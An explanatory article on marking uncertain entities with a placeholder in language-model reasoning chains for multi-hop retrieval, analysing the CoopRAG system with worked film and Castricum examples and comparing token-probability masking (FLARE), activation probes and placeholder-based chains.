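# Marking uncertain steps in a language model's reasoning chain: effects on retrieval and hallucination

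## How one guessed name can spoil a chain of reasoning

Uncertainty marking is a technique for answering questions with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models produce text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. When a model answers a question in several steps, it often has to name a person, place or date that its training barely covered, and it usually guesses. With uncertainty marking, the model instead writes a symbol such as UNCERTAIN in that position. A search program then uses the incomplete reasoning to find documents, and the model fills the gap from them.

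The aim is to reduce hallucination, meaning false statements that the model presents as fact. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents, adds the best matches to the model's input, and has the model answer from them. Lewis and Perez (2020) introduced the approach in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, combining the facts stored in a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) with a searchable index of Wikipedia. The retriever, which ranks documents by how well they match a query, has a good chance of finding the right page if the query contains the right names, but many questions don't contain them.

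### Questions that need more than one fact

Answering a multi-hop question requires finding two or more facts one after another. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of asking for the birthday of Radiohead's singer and songwriter. The question doesn't name him, so a reader has to work out that he is Thom Yorke before looking up the date. The paper calls a name that connects one fact to the next a bridge entity.

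Ko, Seo and Kim (2025) give a harder example in *Cooperative Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Question Answering*, which describes CoopRAG, their system that uses uncertainty marks. The question names two films, *45 Calibre Echo* and *Bons Baisers de Hong Kong*, and asks which one's director died later. To answer it, a model has to identify each film's director, find out when each director died, and compare the dates. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) call this a bridge-comparison question in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*. It draws on four documents, one for each film and one for each director.

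A reasoning chain is the written sequence of intermediate facts that leads from a question to its answer. CoopRAG writes each fact as a triple of head, relation and tail, such as (Castricum, is located in, North Holland). This format makes errors easy to find because each name or date has its own slot.

### The film question without marks

Ko and colleagues show a run in which the model had no marker for uncertain steps. It split the question into sub-questions and then wrote a chain of five triples. The table lists these triples, with relations shortened, next to the true values.

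| Step | Triple the model wrote | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (*45 Calibre Echo*, director, Bruce M. Mitchell) | Bruce M. Mitchell |
| 2 | (*Bons Baisers de Hong Kong*, director, Yvan Chiffre) | Yvan Chiffre |
| 3 | (Bruce M. Mitchell, date of death, 31 December 2020) | 26 September 1952 |
| 4 | (Yvan Chiffre, date of death, 15 May 2000) | 27 September 2016 |
| 5 | (the two directors, later to die, Bruce M. Mitchell) | Yvan Chiffre |

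The model named both directors correctly but invented both death dates. Its final answer was "Bruce M. Mitchell", the wrong director, when the question asked for a film. The right answer is *Bons Baisers de Hong Kong*, a 1975 French parody of James Bond.

Of the two false dates, only Mitchell's was enough to reverse the answer on its own, because it falls after both the invented and the true date for Chiffre. It is also absurd, since Mitchell was born in 1883 and would have died at 137. Chiffre's false date, 2000, is 16 years too early, but it is still later than Mitchell's true date, 1952, so the comparison would have come out right if only Chiffre's date had been wrong.

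Searching for documents did not correct the answer, because the model in the version of CoopRAG without marks does not revisit its chain after the documents arrive. The invented dates therefore stay in the chain up to the final answer. Ko and colleagues picked this single case to illustrate their method, so it shows how such a failure happens but not how often.

### How the damage spreads

The comparison in step 5 is sound given its inputs, since 2020 is later than 2000. The error arose because a later step used what an earlier one had supplied, as later steps are meant to. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives direct evidence that models work this way even when they don't write the steps down. Researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku work out the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California,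 its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

Longer chains have more steps at which a guessed name can spoil the reasoning. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) note that if a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets through *k* steps with probability at most *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. At 90% per step, that limit is about 66% for a chain of four steps.

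Real reasoning steps are not independent, and Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this dependence in *Omanic*. They split four-step questions into their parts and tested recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models got the fourth part wrong 28.3% of the time on average when given correct answers to the earlier parts, and 33.0% of the time when they relied on their own earlier answers. Most failures at the last step would therefore have happened even with correct inputs, and inherited errors added 4.7 percentage points. The parts were multiple-choice questions with four options, which may have let the models recover from a bad input more easily than in open writing.

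A false statement can also lead a model to make further false statements that are consistent with it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that it tended to get wrong, such as whether 9677 is prime. GPT-4 answered no and justified this with an incorrect factorisation, 13 × 745. When asked about such claims separately, it recognised 87% of them as wrong.

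Newer models seem to have less trouble of that kind. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running sum and planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more they planted, the less accurate the models became at later turns, except for "thinking" models, which write out extended reasoning before they answer. But the researchers supplied every number, so the task needed no outside knowledge. The model failed the film question because it lacked two dates, which even flawless comparison could not supply. Similarly, Gu and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by 21.9 points on questions where the model could answer every part on its own, but did not help on questions where it got three of the parts wrong.

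A wrong name can also do damage through the search query. Questions are short, so many systems lengthen the query with text that the model has written, such as sub-questions, a hypothetical answer or a reasoning chain. Correct additions help the retriever, but it ranks documents by their similarity to the whole query, including any false name. *THOR* (2026), a paper on another multi-hop system, illustrates this with a question about which university the author of *The Hobbit* attended. If the first step mistakes someone connected with the film for the author of the book, the next search is about the wrong person. Each later step can then agree with the one before it while the chain moves away from the question.

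Ko and colleagues show this happening with a question about who was in charge of the place where the Dutch town of Castricum is located. Without marks, the model's chain went from the town's name to a Roman camp, then to the emperor Nero. The search then returned an article on Saint Peter, who according to tradition died under Nero, and the model's final answer was Nero. They print no search results from the unmarked run for the film question, but the false dates may have done little harm because the chain also contained the correct names of both directors.

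### Why the model writes a date at all

Language models, as Anthropic puts it, "are always supposed to give a guess for the next word". In the text a model learned from, the words after a phrase like "Bruce M. Mitchell, died on" are nearly always a date. The model therefore writes a date, even though it may have spread its probability thinly over hundreds of possible dates. On the page, that date looks just like one the model has good grounds for.

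*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that even a model trained on error-free text will produce errors, and that rare facts are a main source of them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model (one trained only to predict text) should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The death date of a director who worked mostly in silent films is probably one of these rare facts.

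Developers train models to decline questions they can't answer, but common scoring methods reward a lucky guess over a blank. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default, and that a signal for familiar names switches this default off. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the signal still switches the default off, and the model produces a plausible falsehood. This might explain the film run, where the model correctly named both directors just before it made up their deaths. That explanation is a guess, because Ko and colleagues did not examine the model's internals.

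The form of the task also pushes the model to guess. To obtain its chains, CoopRAG prompts the model to draw "specific facts, relationships, and entities" from its knowledge. If the model can't mark a step as uncertain, a triple about someone's death leaves very little room for anything except a date.

### Datasets and scores

Ko and colleagues tested CoopRAG mainly on three public collections of multi-hop questions:

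- HotpotQA has 112,779 questions, which crowd workers wrote from Wikipedia paragraphs, usually two at a time.
- 2WikiMultihopQA has 192,606 questions, which Ho and colleagues generated from templates using Wikipedia and the database Wikidata, and each comes with the triples that lead to its answer.
- MuSiQue has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, which Trivedi and colleagues built by joining single-hop questions together.

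A wrong guess early in the chain should do more harm on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA. Trivedi and colleagues describe a HotpotQA question that asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The author is Kurt Vonnegut, but a model can answer without working that out, because the accompanying paragraphs mention only one person known for a satirical novel. For MuSiQue, they filtered out joined questions in which a trained model could answer a later part without the answer to the earlier one. Many MuSiQue questions are still short, though. *ConRAG* (2026), a paper on multi-hop retrieval, reports that 1,252 of the 2,417 answerable questions in the validation set have two hops and only 405 have four.

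Researchers score the search and the answer separately. The usual measure for the search is Recall@*k*, the share of the needed documents that appear among the first *k* retrieved. Suppose the first five results for the film question include the articles on both films and on Chiffre, but not the one on Mitchell. Recall@5 is then 75%, because the results contain three of the four needed documents. Recall@2 for the same question can't exceed 50%, because two results can include at most two of the four. *Democratizing GraphRAG* (2026) distinguishes Recall@*k* from Hit@*k*, which counts a question as a full success if at least one needed document is among the first *k* results. Hit@*k* would be a poor measure for multi-hop questions, because the missing document may be the one that decides the answer.

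The strictest common measure for the answer is exact match (EM), the share of answers identical to a reference answer after minor clean-up. *SQuAD* (2016), which introduced an influential reading-comprehension test, ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". "Bons Baisers De Hong Kong." with a full stop would therefore count as correct. "Yvan Chiffre" would score zero, even though the model had worked out the right director. *From Hong Kong with Love*, the film's other title, would also score zero unless the dataset lists it as a second reference answer. Human answers in *SQuAD* scored only 77.0% on exact match, mostly because of extra or missing words that did not change the meaning.

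Exact match (EM) is also a limited measure of hallucination because it scores both an invented answer and "I don't know" as zero. A rise in EM means more right answers, but the number of false answers could have gone up or down.

### Mark, search, fill

CoopRAG changes the film example at three points. First, while writing the chain, the model can put UNCERTAIN in place of a name or date it is not confident about. The retriever then searches with the question, the sub-questions and the incomplete chain. Finally, the model replaces each mark with a value from the retrieved documents before it answers the question. The later two steps depend on the model marking the right places, because a false date it writes with confidence still goes into the query.

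## Asking the model to replace doubtful names with a marker

Ko and colleagues call the marking stage of CoopRAG "question unrolling." A language model writes a list of sub-questions from the question, then a reasoning chain made of triples. If it is not confident about a name or date in the chain, it is supposed to write UNCERTAIN there. The search for documents comes later, so everything in this output comes from the question or the model's memory.

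Ko and colleagues published the system at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in December 2025. They tested it with two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, all weak models by late-2026 standards. They trained the retriever but not the language models, so a model's use of UNCERTAIN depends entirely on its prompt.

The marks are meant to keep doubtful names out of the search query without losing the ones that the model knows.

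### The combined query

The retriever searches with a text that Ko and colleagues call the unrolled question, *U*:

*U* = *Q* || *S* || *R*

*Q* is the original question, *S* is the list of sub-questions and *R* is the reasoning chain. The double bars mean that CoopRAG joins the texts end to end. For the question about which film's director died later, *U* consists of the question, four sub-questions and five triples.

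A chain of *n* triples has this form:

*R* = {(*e*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>1</sub>, *e*′<sub>1</sub>), (*e*<sub>2</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub>, *e*′<sub>2</sub>), …, (*e*<sub>*n*</sub>, *r*<sub>*n*</sub>, FILL)}

Here *e* is the head of a triple, *r* is the relation and *e*′ is the tail. Each head or tail is either something related to the question, such as a person or a film, or the mark UNCERTAIN.

The model has to write FILL in the last tail, where the answer to the question belongs, even if it is sure of the answer. FILL is therefore a placeholder rather than an uncertainty mark, and it keeps the model's guess at the answer out of the query. In the two unmarked runs that Ko and colleagues print, the last tail holds a guessed answer (Bruce M. Mitchell in one, Nero in the other), so those runs differ from the marked ones in more than the missing UNCERTAIN marks.

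The formula has no mark for a doubtful relation, though a chain can go wrong there too. For the question about who was in charge of the place where Castricum is located, the unmarked chain began with (Castricum, is associated with, castra). *Castra* is Latin for a military camp. The triple's main problem is that it leads away from the question, and replacing a name with UNCERTAIN would not have fixed that.

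The marked chain for the same question has different steps. Its first triple puts the town in the province of North Holland, and its second gives Haarlem as the provincial capital. The third has UNCERTAIN where the name of the province's King's Commissioner should go, and the last restates the question with FILL as its tail.

The King's Commissioner heads the provincial government, and the officeholder changes over time, so this seems a sensible place for a mark. But the marked run did better largely because it had a better plan, and it's unclear how much the option of writing UNCERTAIN contributed to that plan. This is a single pair of runs, and language models can produce different chains from one run to the next.

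The model also decides how many steps a question needs, and it seems to choose too many. Ko and colleagues tested CoopRAG on NaturalQuestions, a collection of real search queries that each need only one document, and the model split over 71% of them into two or more sub-questions. Retrieval improved on this dataset too, and they take this as a sign that unrolling also helps with simple questions. But every extra step gives the model more slots to fill or mark. The triple about Haarlem is one such extra step, because you don't need to know a province's capital to find out who governs it.

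### What the prompt says

Ko and colleagues print the whole prompt in an appendix. It introduces the model as an assistant for multi-hop questions and sets out four steps:

1. Work out how many hops the question needs, using all available knowledge "to the fullest extent" and no search tools.
2. Explain briefly how the question breaks down, without giving factual answers.
3. Write independent sub-questions, each answerable with a single piece of information.
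4. Write the chain as triples, with FILL as the tail of the last one.

A list of constraints follows, headed "When creating sub-questions". The model may reuse expressions from the original question, but it must spell out names in full and may not use pronouns or placeholders. Each sub-question has to make sense without the others, and a question that compares two things needs a separate sub-question for the comparison. Under the last constraint, the model should replace an entity with UNCERTAIN "if you are uncertain about an entity or lack confident knowledge about it".

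The model gets no other guidance on marking. Read literally, the rule is in the wrong place, because it appears in a list about sub-questions and the marks belong in the chain. It also conflicts with the ban on placeholders a few lines above it, since CoopRAG's next prompt, which is for filling the gaps, calls UNCERTAIN a placeholder. The output template shows where FILL goes but doesn't include UNCERTAIN. In the printed runs, the model still puts its marks in the chain and not in the sub-questions, so it evidently applied the rule as intended.

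A harder problem is that the prompt doesn't define "uncertain". It contains no worked example, confidence scale or threshold. If a model gives Yvan Chiffre a 60% chance of being the right director, the prompt doesn't specify whether the model should name him or use the marker.

The best threshold depends on how much a wrong name costs. Suppose that a correct name improves the search by an amount *g*, a wrong name harms it by an amount *c*, and a mark does neither. A name that is right with probability *p* is then worth writing if *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as

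*p* > *c* / (*g* + *c*)

If a wrong name does as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should write any name that is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong name does three times as much harm, the model should write only names that are at least 75% likely to be right. A model that is 60% confident in the name Chiffre should therefore write it in the first case and replace it with the marker in the second. CoopRAG leaves this choice to the model, and four different models may well have each chosen differently.

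Other parts of the prompt encourage the model to give names by telling it to use its knowledge "to the fullest extent" and to supply specific facts in the chain. The model could follow both these instructions and the rule about uncertainty by using everything it knows and marking the rest. But the phrase "to the fullest extent" might also lead it to write down a half-remembered name. Ko and colleagues don't report trying other wordings of the rule, so it's hard to say how much the phrasing matters.

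### How a guess can get past the marks

According to Ko and colleagues, the later stages of CoopRAG can draw only on knowledge that the model is certain about. This would be true if the model marked every doubtful name and if names could appear only in the chain. But the query also contains the sub-questions, which have to spell out names in full.

In the Castricum run, for example, the first sub-question is which province the town is in, and the third is "Who is the King's Commissioner of North Holland?" The original question doesn't mention North Holland, so the model answered the first sub-question from memory and wrote the answer into the third. This was hard to avoid, because each sub-question must be answerable on its own and must not contain a placeholder.

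North Holland is correct here. If the model had placed Castricum in South Holland, the query would have been about the wrong official, and a mark in the first triple would not have removed the false name from the sub-question. The output order makes this worse, because the model writes the sub-questions first and so names a province before it reaches the slot where it could mark doubt. It would probably then repeat that province in the chain to stay consistent.

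A model can avoid the problem by describing a person or place instead of giving a name. The second Castricum sub-question uses "the province where Castricum is found", and the sub-questions in the film example ask when "the director of 45 Calibre Echo" died. These descriptions are neither pronouns nor placeholders, and they add no guesses to the query. However, the prompt doesn't recommend them, and it arguably discourages them by requiring spelled-out names.

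### The film question with marks

For the film question, the model wrote one sub-question about the director of each film and one about each director's date of death. It left out the sub-question comparing the two, which the prompt also required. The table shows the chain it wrote next, and the last column shows what the unmarked run, described earlier, had in the same slots.

| Step | Triple in the marked run | The unmarked run's values for the marked slots |
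|---|---|---|
| 1 | (*45 Calibre Echo*, was directed by, Bruce M. Mitchell) | No marks |
| 2 | (UNCERTAIN, was directed by, UNCERTAIN) | *Bons Baisers de Hong Kong* (correct), Yvan Chiffre (correct) |
| 3 | (UNCERTAIN, died on, UNCERTAIN) | Bruce M. Mitchell (correct), 31 December 2020 (false) |
| 4 | (Yvan Chiffre, died on, UNCERTAIN) | 15 May 2000 (false) |
| 5 | (Between the directors of the two films, the one who died later is, FILL) | Bruce M. Mitchell (false) |

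The first triple is correct and has no markers. The second should connect *Bons Baisers de Hong Kong* with its director, but the model replaced both the title and the director with markers. It had no reason to doubt the title, which is given in the question. The triple then means only that somebody directed something, which is no use to a retriever.

In the third triple, the model put a marker where the unmarked run had an invented date in 2020, the error that reversed that run's answer. But the model also replaced Bruce M. Mitchell's name with a marker, though it had named him in the first triple.

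This second blank makes the chain ambiguous, because UNCERTAIN has no number or label to show which gaps refer to the same person. The tail of one triple is often the head of the next, so a reader could take the unnamed person in the third triple to be the unnamed director in the second, who is Chiffre. The completed chain confirms that the gap stands for Mitchell, but a reader can only work this out by noticing that Chiffre has his own triple, the fourth. "The director of 45 Calibre Echo", a phrase the model had just used in a sub-question, would have been clear.

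The fourth triple names Yvan Chiffre and marks his date of death as uncertain. Again, the mark on the date is a good one, but the name is odd. Chiffre does not appear in the question, so the model must have recalled him from memory. The only reason to include him is that he directed *Bons Baisers de Hong Kong*, a fact the model had marked as uncertain two triples earlier.

The last triple has a smaller flaw. It is worded so that FILL must be a person, but the question is about which film, so even a correct value for FILL would not be the answer. CoopRAG's later stages still produced the right film despite this flaw and the surplus gaps.

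The first four triples have eight slots for names, titles and dates. Judging by the unmarked run, the model would have filled two of them wrongly and six correctly. It marked both of the wrong ones and three of the correct ones, so three of its five marks were unnecessary. This count is rough because the model might have recalled different values on another run. Ko and colleagues describe the marks in this example as covering the directors' death dates and do not comment on the other three marks.

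The unnecessary marks did little damage because the names they replaced appear elsewhere in the query. The missing title is in the question and in two of the sub-questions, Mitchell's name is in the first triple, and Chiffre's is in the fourth. But if the model had also blanked Chiffre's name in the fourth triple, the query would not have included it. His article contains one of the two dates that decide the answer. Unnecessary marks therefore do the most harm when they replace bridge entities such as Chiffre, because supplying those entities is much of the reason for writing a chain.

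### Whether the marks follow the model's doubt

UNCERTAIN is a predicted word like any other. The model's knowledge of the fact affects that prediction, but so do the prompt and the text it has just written. In the film run, the model marks the same director as doubtful in one triple but not in another, which would be surprising if it were checking its confidence in each fact.

The model may have added the surplus marks because it doubted the second triple as a whole and removed everything except the relation. That would explain the missing title, but not the fourth triple, where it removed only the date. Alternatively, the model may have been repeating itself, since language models tend to continue patterns and the four slots of the second and third triples are all UNCERTAIN, one after another. Both explanations are guesses, and the printed example isn't enough to confirm either.

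Ko and colleagues measured entropy at the marks, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words rather than strongly favouring one. Depending on the dataset, average entropy was 8.6 to 9.9 times as high when the model wrote UNCERTAIN as immediately afterwards. The researchers suggest that marking uncertainty explicitly may prevent hallucinations.

The drop is weaker evidence than it looks. The text right after a mark is mostly punctuation that the format requires, such as a closing quotation mark and a comma, which any model can predict with near certainty. Entropy would probably also fall after a name. It would be more useful to compare the slots that the model marked with those where it wrote a name. Still, the high entropy at the marks suggests that the model often came close to writing a name instead of UNCERTAIN. If so, it's not surprising that a model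 would mark Chiffre in one triple and name him in another.

The paper does not report how often the marked names would have been wrong or how often the unmarked names were right, which are the most important figures for judging this kind of method. CoopRAG scores higher with marks than without them, but that comparison cannot replace these figures, partly because the version without marks also skips the step in which the model completes its chain from the documents.

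Ko and colleagues could have checked the marks against data they already had, the reference triples that Ho and colleagues supply with the questions in 2WikiMultihopQA. For each marked slot, a researcher could ask the model for its best guess and compare that with the reference. Comparing the names in unmarked slots with the reference would show how many false names the model failed to mark. This would take some judgement, because the model's relations won't always match the reference ones, but the dataset has enough questions to give a usable estimate.

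The closest available figure comes from a different system. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave a model a very similar instruction, to write a marker whenever it was unsure of a fact. Before they trained the model to use the marker, only 38% of its wrong answers across six sets of factual questions included one. Missing that many errors would be worrying for CoopRAG. However, about 41% of the untrained model's responses lacked a properly completed answer line, so some of the failures may have come from formatting rather than false beliefs.

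Results from mathematics are even worse. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, asked four small open models to state their confidence after every step of a solution. At the step where they made their first mistake, their average confidence was at least 95%. Calculation errors may be harder for a model to detect than gaps in its knowledge of film directors, so marks on names could be more accurate than these confidence ratings.

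## Two other ways to decide what is left blank

CoopRAG relies on the model to report where it is uncertain. A system can instead measure uncertainty from the probabilities the model assigned to its words, or it can leave blank every name and date that the question doesn't give, regardless of uncertainty. Researchers had tried both methods by 2023, two years before CoopRAG.

### Measuring doubt from token probabilities

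Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program can record the probability of the token the model picks.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, used these probabilities in a system called FLARE. They tested it with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation that is now long out of date. FLARE searches once with the user's question to get started, and then builds its answer one sentence at a time:

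1. The model drafts the next sentence without looking at any documents.
2. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, FLARE keeps the sentence.
3. Otherwise, FLARE turns the draft into a search query, retrieves documents, and has the model write the sentence again with those documents in its input.

A draft with a wrong name in it would make a bad query. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a model that writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware. FLARE therefore removes doubtful tokens from the query, using a second threshold, β. If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability of token *i*, the two rules are:

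- Search if *p*<sub>*i*</sub> < θ for at least one token in the sentence.
- Remove token *i* from the query if *p*<sub>*i*</sub> < β.

Instead of removing the doubtful words, FLARE can have a second model write a question about each doubtful phrase, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

For 2WikiMultihopQA, Jiang and colleagues set θ to 0.8 and β to 0.4, so FLARE searches if any token in a drafted sentence has a probability below 0.8 but removes only the tokens below 0.4. In the example below, the model drafts the false statement from the film question, "Bruce M. Mitchell died on 31 December 2020". The probabilities in the table are invented, and each word counts as one token.

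| Word | Invented probability | Below θ (0.8)? | Below β (0.4)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruce | 0.93 | No | No |
| M. | 0.97 | No | No |
| Mitchell | 0.99 | No | No |
| died | 0.62 | Yes | No |
| on | 0.88 | No | No |
| 31 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| December | 0.12 | Yes | Yes |
| 2020 | 0.07 | Yes | Yes |

Four words fall below 0.8, and one is enough to trigger a search. Three fall below 0.4, so the query becomes "Bruce M. Mitchell died on". This keeps the correct name and drops the false date, which is better than blanking both, as CoopRAG's model did at the same step.

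### How much the masking helped

Jiang and colleagues tested four values of β on 500 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA:

| Masking threshold β | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (no masking) | 48.8 |
| 0.2 | 49.8 |
| 0.4 | 51.0 |
| 0.6 | 50.6 |

The best setting beat no masking by 2.2 points, or 11 questions out of 500. Jiang and colleagues conclude that doubtful words distract the retriever. The pattern fits that conclusion, but the evidence is weak. With 500 questions, chance alone can easily move a single score by two points. All four runs used the same questions, which reduces the noise, but the paper reports no significance test.

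The runs with and without masking may also have differed in how often FLARE searched. The exact match score and three related scores without masking are identical to those from another experiment in the paper, in which FLARE searched at every sentence. If Jiang and colleagues reused that run, part of the gain could come from searching less often. This wouldn't affect the six-question difference between thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4.

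By the earlier rule of thumb for when a name is worth writing, a threshold of 0.4 would mean that a wrong word harms the search about two-thirds as much as a right one helps it. This estimate is loose because the test included only four values and a token's probability is not the same as its chance of being true.

Removing words (masking) and writing questions worked about equally well when Jiang and colleagues compared them on two tasks that call for longer answers. On a set of ambiguous questions with hints, exact match was 45.7 with masking and 46.2 with written questions. On a summarisation task, both methods scored 53.4 for factual consistency. Masking takes less computation because it doesn't need another call to a model.

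### What a low probability can mean

A model can give a word a low probability because it is uncertain about the fact or because it could have worded the same fact differently. Suppose a model is 90% confident that Yvan Chiffre died on 27 September 2016, but is equally likely to start the date with "27" or "September". Either word then has a probability of only 0.45, so FLARE would search for the date despite the model's high confidence in it. With four equally likely first words, each would have a probability of about 0.23, and FLARE would also remove the chosen word from the query. The word "died" in the table may have scored only 0.62 because the model could have written "passed away".

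One remedy is semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) compared it with simpler measures on long answers by Llama 3.3 70B. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen false entity as more doubtful than a randomly chosen true one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Semantic entropy and ordinary token entropy both scored 0.71, so grouping by meaning did not help there. Token-level measures are evidently unreliable for reasons besides variation in wording.

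On short trivia answers, token entropy did much better, at 0.84. A slot in a triple holds little more than a name or a date, so it is more like a trivia answer than a sentence in an essay. Token probabilities might therefore work better on CoopRAG's chains than they did on FLARE's sentences, though this is a guess.

A high probability can be misleading too, since each word's probability depends on the words before it. If a model generates the first name "Yvan" with a probability of 0.2, it may follow with "Chiffre" at 0.98, because its training data included few other Yvans in French film. FLARE would then remove "Yvan" and leave the doubtful surname in the query.

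A model can also be confidently wrong about a whole name, and then FLARE doesn't search at all. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier findings that a large model's low probabilities often indicate a lack of knowledge, and they build on this without checking it for text-davinci-003. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) lists several successors to FLARE that use more elaborate internal signals, and warns that such signals "may not reliably indicate correctness". In *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG* (2025), one of these successors, DRAGIN, writes several wrong tokens before it searches, and in two other cases it never searches. These are hand-picked cases from a paper that proposes a rival method. FLARE partly avoids the delay by drafting the whole sentence first, but this means generating drafts that it then throws away.

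Still, the signal has some value with newer systems. In *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026), a model's conclusions at individual steps were generally less accurate when its average token uncertainty was higher.

A more practical obstacle is that some models don't expose their probabilities, as *AB-RAG* (2026) notes. One likely reason for withholding them is that detailed probabilities make it easier for a competitor to train a copy of the model. The usual substitute is to ask the model the same question several times and treat agreement among the answers as confidence, which takes several times as much computation.

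### Probes on the model's internal activations

Recent work looks for doubt further inside the model. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Obeso and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. To get training labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet check the entities in the models' answers by searching the web. Their simplest probe gives each token *i* a score between 0 and 1:

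*p*<sub>*i*</sub> = σ(**w** · **h**<sub>*i*</sub> + *b*)

Here **h**<sub>*i*</sub> is the list of activations at one layer of the model, **w** and *b* are weights that the probe learns, and σ is a function that maps the result to between 0 and 1. A name or date gets the highest score of any of its tokens. A high enough score for "Yvan" would therefore leave all of "Yvan Chiffre" blank, which solves the problem of the stray surname.

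This probe scored an AUC of 0.87 on the long answers, compared with 0.71 for token entropy. When Obeso and colleagues allowed each method to flag 10% of the true entities by mistake, the probe caught 65% of the false ones and token entropy caught 30%. A stronger version, which also adjusts the model, caught 72%. The labels behind these figures are imperfect. In a test with planted errors, the labelling method found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

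These probes may not suit multi-hop questions. Obeso and colleagues trained them to spot fabricated entities, and warn that many errors instead link real entities in the wrong way. A wrong bridge entity is often a real person, such as Nero, whom CoopRAG's model gave as the person in charge of a Dutch province. However, the simple probe scored 0.95 on trivia questions, where most wrong answers are presumably real names too.

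The main probe system of 2026 comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) attaches two probes to Google's Gemma 3 12B. One finds passages that make a checkable claim, and the other estimates the probability that each claim is false. At a threshold of 0.7, 85% of the claims the probes flagged were false, and the probes caught 56% of all false claims. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim.

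Prasad and colleagues also tested whether Gemma could report what the probes found. They generated up to 256 attempts at fixing each false claim and picked the best one, either with probes or by asking Gemma to grade its attempts from 1 to 10. With 256 attempts, the ones picked by probes succeeded almost 15 percentage points more often. The experiment involved grading corrections, not marking doubtful names, but it suggests that a model's activations can contain useful information that its answers leave out, even when it is asked. CoopRAG's prompt may miss some of the model's uncertainty for the same reason.

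Other groups have worked on marking whole phrases instead of scattered tokens. *CORTEX* (2026) scores each token of an answer and then smooths the scores, so that neighbouring tokens tend to get the same label. A setting controls how strongly it favours long stretches. But *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that probes score lower at finding the exact words, which is harder than judging a whole answer.

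Probes need access to activations, which companies don't normally provide for closed models. One possible workaround is to have an open model read the closed model's text and to probe the open model. Obeso and colleagues found that probes lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUC when applied to text from a different model, and *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) applies the idea to individual phrases. Obeso and colleagues and Prasad and colleagues used their flags to have the model decline to answer or reconsider its claim, not to blank out names in a search query. A false alarm might do less harm in a search query, where it only removes a helpful name, than in an answer, where it can deprive the user of a correct fact.

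### Leaving every unknown open

A system doesn't need to measure the model's uncertainty if the model never writes a value from memory. The model can plan the reasoning and put a placeholder wherever the question doesn't supply a value, even if it could produce the correct one.

Su, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-Structured Chain-of-Thought*, did this by showing Llama models a few hand-written examples. One of their questions asks to which jurisdiction the flag of a certain country applies, and identifies the country only as the home of the Bahamas Securities Exchange. The chain has two triples:

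1. (Bahamas Securities Exchange, country, #1)
2. (flag of the #1, applies to jurisdiction, #2)

The answer to the question is whatever fills #2. Gaps with the same number stand for the same thing, so a reader can tell that the flag belongs to the country in the first triple. CoopRAG's UNCERTAIN marks are not numbered. The numbers also give the order in which to fill the gaps, because the system can't look up the flag until it has filled #1.

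The rule can also waste lookups. In this example, the country is easy to guess from the name of the exchange, but the system still looks up that it is the Bahamas. It uses the model's memory only for gaps that its other sources can't fill, because Su and colleagues consider memory less reliable.

The model has no names to get wrong at this stage, so the remaining risk is a bad plan. Su and colleagues have the model write several chains for each question, discard those that break the format, and choose among the rest by a vote. The format check removes chains that a program can't read, but a correctly formatted chain can still fail to lead to the answer. When they examined errors by hand, they found that faulty chains caused 3% of them on 2WikiMultihopQA and 26% on MuSiQue. The difference may arise because 2WikiMultihopQA builds its questions from templates, which makes a few examples more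 helpful.

### Training a model to write placeholders

In *Efficient Tool Use with Chain-of-Abstraction Reasoning*, Gao, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama models to write placeholders such as y1 and y2, rather than prompting them with examples. They proposed that a model could then learn general ways of reasoning without also having to produce the facts. Even for arithmetic, the model writes [20 + 35 = y1] and then [90 − y1 = y2], and a calculator works out that y1 is 55.

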